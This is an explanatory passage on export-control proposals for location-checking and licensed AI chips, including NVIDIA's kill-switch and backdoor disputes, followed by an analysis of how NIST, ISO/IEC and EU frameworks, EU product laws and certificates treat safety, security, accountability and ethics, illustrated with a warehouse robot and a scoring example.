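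By July 2026 the Chip Security Act was expected to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which would require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act in the negotiated text. On 9 December both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

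### A safer chip or a safer world

Supporters of location checks argue that the world will be safer if fewer AI chips reach people who might use them to develop weapons or attack computer systems. The checks do not make a chip itself less likely to overheat or miscalculate. The safety that supporters describe depends on chips, owners and governments together, so no laboratory can confirm it by testing a chip. Supporters would need evidence of how many chips are diverted, what harm those chips do, and how much the checks would reduce that harm.

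Even a perfect location check would not catch remote use, because the chip is where it should be. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The defence bill would separately make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access (legal permits, not the digital licences that a chip reads), according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. Every month, makers also sell more chips that cannot report on or restrict their owners, and those chips will remain in use for years.

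Chips that need a licence to run could make some machines more dangerous. NVIDIA's chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop might injure someone. O'Gara and colleagues would limit the functions to the riskiest hardware and exempt products such as gaming chips. That would remove most of the danger, though a hospital that rents time on a data-centre chip could still be affected. When a licence expires, slowing the chip down after several weeks of warnings would be safer than stopping it at once.

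### Secure for whom

Whether these functions make a chip more secure depends on who counts as an attacker. Chip designers have mostly tried to protect the user's secrets from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that for a governance function, the user may be the attacker. The chip has to hold a key that its owner can't read, and the meter has to keep counting even when the owner doesn't want it to. The US Commerce Department may therefore consider such a chip secure while its owner regards part of it as hostile.

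The attacker's resources matter too. O’Gara and colleagues use an existing classification with three levels:

- **Minimally adversarial:** the owner won't spend much on an attack and is very reluctant to be caught.
- **Covertly adversarial:** the owner will spend a lot but still wants to avoid being caught.
- **Openly adversarial:** the owner will spend a great deal and doesn't care who notices.

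A tamper-evident seal, which lets an inspector see quickly that someone has opened a case, may be enough for the first level, but it will not stop a government at the third. Existing protections come mostly from small, low-power devices such as smart cards, and engineers have not tested them much on accelerators that draw hundreds of watts.

NVIDIA has publicly objected that outside control of chips also helps criminals. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement of 5 August 2025, the company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while letting government agencies with legal authority listen in. Researchers found flaws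 in the chip, the public distrusted it, and few people used it.

The argument is strong against a kill switch but weaker against a location check. The Clipper system relied on government access to keys that unlocked private conversations, while a landmark server needs no key to the owner's data and can't switch anything off. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the Chip Security Act's location checks would still create new vulnerabilities. They could, because any extra software that responds to outside messages may contain mistakes. But owners already accept this risk for remote maintenance, and the size of the extra risk depends on the design.

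Licences are closer to the kill switch NVIDIA fears, since a provider could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, though only once the current one expired. Anyone who stole the provider's signing key or pressured its staff could affect every chip that depended on that provider. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that this central control would attract attackers and could tempt governments to abuse it. They raise the possibility of several parties issuing licences together. If any three of five countries could approve a licence, for example, no single country could shut down the chips or keep them running.

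The owner also needs the chip to be available. If a governance function wrongly stopped each chip once in ten years, it would interrupt the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used to train Llama 3 about four and a half times a day, on top of the eight or so daily interruptions that Meta recorded. Some measures benefit both the regulator and the owner. Encrypting the links between chips could help a regulator verify which chips are connected, and would also make it harder for a thief to copy the owner's model.

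### A location is not an explanation

A signed location report ties a reply to one chip, which is traceability. Answerability requires somebody to explain how the chip got there.

Congress has inquired into NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Fortune reported. On 3 December 2026, he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his opening statement, Huang denied that NVIDIA had knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News (2026), *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

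Location checks would make it harder for a seller to deny that it acted "knowingly". If its chips stop replying from Malaysia, the seller has a reason to ask the buyer about them, and can't easily plead ignorance if it doesn't. But the checks would not show what the seller did to investigate the buyer beforehand. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) says that Huang could not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed or what it had done to vet the company. The document comes from the committee's Republican majority, which chose what to include. Still, details of the sales and vetting would have to come from NVIDIA's staff and sales records, because the chips don't store that information.

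The authority that runs the checks must also be accountable. If network congestion makes a chip in Hanoi seem to be in China and the owner loses a licence as a result, the owner needs someone to appeal to. O'Gara and colleagues call for clear rules on who may see the information and what officials may do with it, and for a review of those rules at least once a year.

### Checking that the chip does nothing else

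In a location check, the US government needs evidence that each reply comes from the right chip, and the chip's Malaysian owner needs evidence that it reports only its location. Attestation can help provide the government's evidence, but it can't by itself show the owner that approved software is harmless.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that the company made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It demanded documentation from the company, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

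NVIDIA answered with a statement on 5 August, written by its chief security officer, David Reber. His past cybersecurity work for the US government, mentioned in MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), may have made the statement less reassuring to Beijing.

The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA could not prove there was none, since tests can't easily rule out a hidden function. The press reported later in August that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. By January 2026 China had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy a more powerful NVIDIA chip, the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Reuters linked this change to China's need for AI chips and its wish to develop its own. China's decisions about NVIDIA chips are therefore poor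 evidence of whether the H20 had a backdoor.

A documented location function would in some ways be easier to check than a denial. The maker could publish its source code, and engineers could prove that the small part holding the secret key behaves as specified. The owner could also limit how much data the function sends. If each chip could send only one kilobyte a day, leaking a model with a trillion 16-bit weights through one chip would take over five million years. But a short encryption key would fit in a single reply, so the owner would still need assurance that the function can't access the rest of the chip.

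In December 2025, NVIDIA announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in. NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The software uses NVIDIA's servers and was to come first to its Blackwell chips (APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*).

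This is consistent with the August 2025 statement, in which NVIDIA distinguished hardware kill switches from optional software that the user controls. The distinction may not last, because Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. If so, those customers' software will have no kill switch, but they will no longer decide whether to run it.

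### Privacy and second-hand chips

A data centre is hard to hide, so the location of its chips reveals little that is private. Usage reports are more sensitive. From them, a competitor could learn that a company has begun a large training run, or a foreign government could learn how much computing an army uses. O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push AI developers to work faster and take less care. They recommend that chips disclose only narrowly specified facts, to as few people as possible.

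Privacy can also conflict with the location check. Some developers want to keep their most valuable models on computers with no internet connection, and a chip on such a computer can't respond to a landmark server. Its owner could instead use a licence loaded by hand. The government would then learn less about the chip but have more power over it.

These restrictions could make chips harder to reuse, which is an environmental concern within ethical standards. A university that buys old accelerators may not qualify for licences, and if the licence provider closes, working chips could become electronic waste. One design allows each chip to exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others, which would make it harder to sell the chips separately. Some anti-tampering measures permanently disable the chip, so a false alarm could destroy expensive equipment.

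O'Gara and colleagues note that if owners replace their accelerators after about three years, attackers have less time to study each design. But Google assumed six years of use when it estimated its chips' emissions. Scrapping a chip after three would roughly double its manufacturing emissions per year of service, though the replacement might save enough electricity to make up for this. A regulator could reduce the waste by issuing a permanent licence once a chip is too slow to matter for the most advanced AI, so that schools and small companies could keep using it.

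## How laws, standards and certificates divide and combine the five properties

Chips that report on their owners are mostly still proposals, but a company that sells the warehouse robot in Europe must already follow certain laws and can choose from several voluntary frameworks and certificates. None of these laws, frameworks or certificates uses exactly the five properties, and the same word can mean different things in each.

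### Three lists of characteristics

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the framework for managing AI risks from the US standards agency NIST, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The ISO/IEC trustworthiness vocabulary lists fifteen. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements chosen by an expert group advising the Commission.

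| Property | NIST | ISO/IEC | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Separate | Separate | Merged with security, accuracy and reliability |
| Security | Merged with resilience | Split into security, integrity, availability and authenticity | Merged with safety |
| Accountability | Merged with transparency | One entry with two meanings | Separate, but traceability comes under transparency |
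| Ethical standards | Only privacy and fairness | Only privacy | Privacy, fairness and the environment |
| Trustworthiness | The name for the whole list | The name for the whole list, with a demand for verification | The name for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust |

When a framework merges two properties, a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other. A robot that restarts properly after a power cut is resilient, but the restart doesn't show that it can keep out an intruder. NIST acknowledges that security and resilience are distinct, but an assessor who records one result for both could credit the robot with both because of the restart alone.

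NIST also took its definition of safety from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, but it wrote its own definition of security, based on preventing unauthorised access and use. That definition fits poorly with its list of common security concerns, which includes inputs designed to fool a model. An attacker can supply such an input without access to anything, for example by putting up a printed pattern that makes the robot overlook people.

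The frameworks differ on how transparency relates to accountability. For NIST, accountability presupposes transparency, whereas the ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a transparent system as one that implies "openness and accountability". The ISO/IEC version is harder to defend, because openness doesn't by itself make anyone answerable. The EU group put traceability under transparency, and responsibility and redress under accountability, which comes closer to separating keeping records from having to answer for them. Another ISO/IEC definition, from 2022 and quoted in the glossary from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, adds that a person or entity is accountable "to another person or entity", much as Bovens requires a forum.

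Small differences in wording can also affect how hard a definition is to meet. The same glossary defines robustness as maintaining performance under "any circumstances", which no vision model can do. The ISO/IEC vocabulary changed this to "a variety of circumstances", so almost any model can qualify if its maker chooses the circumstances.

The largest gap in the three lists is the treatment of workers. None has a heading for the people who mine a robot's metals or make its chips. NIST's "fair" characteristic concerns bias and discrimination, so it might cover a vision model that fails to detect dark-skinned workers, but not a chip worker whose employer has taken her passport.

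Leaving out the workers in a system's supply chain was a choice. These frameworks describe AI systems, and two identical systems can have very different supply chains, which might explain why they omit the workers. But environmental damage can differ in the same way, and the EU group included it. Its full guidelines even recommend examining the environmental effects of a system's entire supply chain. A buyer who relies on any of the three lists has to add the workers to it.

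NIST is revising its framework. The White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a version for critical infrastructure that would cover industrial control systems, which are more like the robot's safety controller than most AI software is.

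### The warehouse robot under EU law

EU law divides the robot differently, according to what might go wrong and what its software is for.

| Law | When it applies | What it covers on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Injuries, including those an attacker causes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Attacks, whether or not they could injure anyone |
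| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Learned models that protect people |
| AI Act, applied directly | From 2 December 2027 | AI that monitors or evaluates workers |

The Product Liability Directive covers compensation, and the Forced Labour Regulation covers forced labour in the supply chain.

Until 20 January 2027, the robot falls under a machinery directive from 2006. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, then replaces it and makes "protection against corruption" an essential health and safety requirement. Corruption here means unwanted changes to signals, software or data. The maker must protect anything critical to safety from both accidental changes, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and intentional ones, such as a dismissed contractor reprogramming the safety controller.

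This is close to Leveson's view that one analysis should cover every cause of an injury. But the Machinery Regulation deals with security only where an attack could create a danger. This rule doesn't prohibit a competitor from copying the camera footage or require the maker to protect it.

The Machinery Regulation also requires some traceability. The robot must collect evidence of changes to its safety software, and the maker must enable a log of these changes that is kept for five years after each upload. But the log is only for showing authorities that the robot complies. To see it, an injured worker would have to rely on other laws, such as the disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive.

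Most machine makers can assess their own designs and attach the CE mark themselves. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists this route, "internal production control", alongside others that involve an independent body. The maker must use an independent body if a robot relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to keep people safe. A robot that uses a laser scanner for this would not need one, but a robot that uses a vision model might. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. Excluding such models would be odd, because a fixed model can also fail to detect a kneeling worker.

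The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 law on products that contain software or connect to other devices. It covers the robot and an accelerator sold separately, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. From December 2027, makers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must already report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it.

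The AI Act, also from 2024, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. These requirements include managing risks, checking training data, keeping logs, and ensuring that people can oversee the system. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires an independent assessment of the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, does not count AI used only for convenience or automation as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A maker therefore can't avoid the rules just by calling a person-detecting model an efficiency feature.

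The July amendment also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a 2026 article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved rather than dropped, which will be true if the Commission adds the requirements on time. A surgical robot remains directly under the AI Act because the amendment did not move medical devices.

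The AI Act can still apply to how the robot's cameras are used. If the manager uses AI with the cameras to time workers' breaks and rate their performance, that use is high-risk whatever machine the cameras are on, and the employer will have to tell the workers about it. The same camera may therefore fall under machinery law when it is used to detect a kneeling worker and under the AI Act when it is used to time that worker's breaks.

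A supplier that sells the first copy of its monitoring software in November 2027 can keep selling copies without meeting the high-risk requirements unless it significantly changes the design. This protects companies from redoing finished work, but it also gives them a reason not to improve the software.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly provided more time. This description fits the monitoring software, whose requirements apply 16 months later than planned but are largely unchanged. It fits machinery less well, because a different law will now contain the requirements.

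### When passing one test counts as passing another

EU law sometimes lets a manufacturer use compliance with one requirement as proof of compliance with another. This makes sense only if a product that meets the first requirement would also meet the second.

Under the July amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. This shortcut is reasonable in principle because both requirements concern the same property. However, the AI Act also covers attacks on learned models, such as tampering with training data or using the printed pattern, and good passwords and timely updates give no protection against the pattern.

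The Cyber Resilience Act partly deals with this, because the maker's declaration of conformity must show the level of protection that the AI Act requires. The shortcut is therefore justified if the maker has tested the model against such attacks, but not if the declaration covers only ordinary software security. A model that resists every attack can still fail to detect a kneeling worker, and the shortcut doesn't extend to accuracy or robustness, although the AI Act puts them in the same article as cybersecurity.

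The warehouse robot may not benefit from this shortcut, because its AI requirements will be in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission would probably have to repeat the rule in that regulation.

The Machinery Regulation similarly lets a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme count towards its requirement for protection against corruption, but only as far as the certificate covers that requirement. This limit matters because a test with skilled attackers is good evidence of whether a product resists tampering by someone like the dismissed contractor, but provides little evidence of whether cosmic rays could corrupt it.

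Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, makers can also use "harmonised" standards written for the AI Act. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Using the AI Act standards for machinery is easy to justify because the Commission is to model the machinery requirements on those in the Act.

Companies have few European standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, and it covers quality management at companies that provide AI. A robot maker can use it to show that the company is well organised, but has no harmonised standard yet for showing that a vision model is accurate.

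### What certificates show

The SC 42 glossary lists products, management systems and organisations as separate things to certify. NTIA also distinguishes conformity assessment, which demonstrates that something meets specified requirements, from an audit, which can examine a system more broadly. Buyers therefore need to find out what a certificate covers and which requirements the assessor used.

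| Certificate | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety, such as IEC 61508 | A chip, controller or protective function | The vision model's blind spots, and whether the robot fits the chip maker's assumptions |
| Common Criteria | A particular version of a product, often a chip or software | Attacks outside the stated claims, and later versions |
| IEC 62443 | A development process, a component or a control system, depending on the part of the standard | Attackers stronger than the stated level |
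| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether any particular model works |
| Supplier audit | Usually one factory over a few days | Mines and factories further up the supply chain |

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security. The maker writes down what the product protects and against whom, and a laboratory checks those claims. Levels 1 to 7 describe how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims, not how ambitious they were. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 achieved level 4 under requirements written for an assumed "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The certificate was valid, but it was little evidence of security on the open internet, where many users are hostile.

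IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems whose security levels describe the attacker. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, while level 4 covers attackers with sophisticated methods and extensive resources. These levels are numbered like safety integrity levels (SILs) but measure something different. SIL 2 limits how often a protective function may fail dangerously, whereas security level 2 requires resistance to an attacker with simple tools and little motivation, so a component can meet one without meeting the other.

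ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. An assessor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and follows up on problems. Passing the assessment is useful evidence of accountability because it shows that somebody is responsible for answering questions. But a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still release a model that nobody tested on kneeling people, if the procedures don't require that test.

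The warehouse operator could collect all five certificates and still have no evidence that the robot detects kneeling people in that building. This gap matters most if the robot relies on cameras instead of a laser scanner.

### A single score or label

Few buyers have time to read five certificates. A single score would let a small warehouse compare robots quickly and give makers a reason to improve a rating that customers could see. It could also help honest makers charge for responsible sourcing, which buyers can't check for themselves. The EU's energy labels similarly made efficiency easy to compare.

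Combining the results causes problems. Suppose an assessor scores two robots from 0 to 100 on each property, with 60 as the minimum acceptable score. Robot A has a separately wired scanner that protects workers well, but anyone nearby can watch through its cameras and erase its maps.

| | Safety | Security | Accountability | Ethical standards | Trustworthiness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
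| Robot A | 95 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 77 |
| Robot B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Robot A has the higher average even though its security is unacceptable. Giving security more weight can reverse the order. If the other properties share the remaining weight equally, Robot A scores higher when security has 20% of the weight, but Robot B scores higher when it has 23%. It is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to justify choosing 20% rather than 23%.

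Multiplying the scores and taking the fifth root penalises low scores more heavily. Robot A then gets 67, below Robot B but still above the minimum of 60. Using the lowest score instead gives Robot A 20 and Robot B 75. This method fits NIST's view that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". But a robot that scored 20 on everything would also get 20, although it would be far more likely to injure someone than Robot A.

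All these methods also assume that a 75 for safety is comparable to a 75 for ethical standards, even though the first describes a robot in a building and the second describes companies in several countries. Trustworthiness is awkward as a fifth score. As an umbrella term it includes the other four, so scoring it counts them twice, and in the narrower sense it describes how good the evidence for them is.

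Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars, gives each car a single rating of up to five stars. To earn them, the car must reach a minimum in every area of assessment, so excellent protection for passengers can't make up for poor protection of pedestrians. In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposed a label for AI with no overall score. It would give separate grades for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

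A robot label could combine these ideas by showing one mark for meeting every minimum, with separate results underneath. Robot A would not get the mark, and a buyer could see that it failed on security. The label should also name the robot's software version, the kind of building it was tested for and the factories covered by the supplier audit.

The label would also need an expiry date, because a newly published exploit can suddenly make a secure robot insecure. Singapore's cybersecurity label for consumer devices is valid only while the maker provides security updates, for up to three years. A warehouse robot may work for ten years or more, so somebody would have to pay for several reassessments, and the label would need to make clear when a reassessment had not been done.
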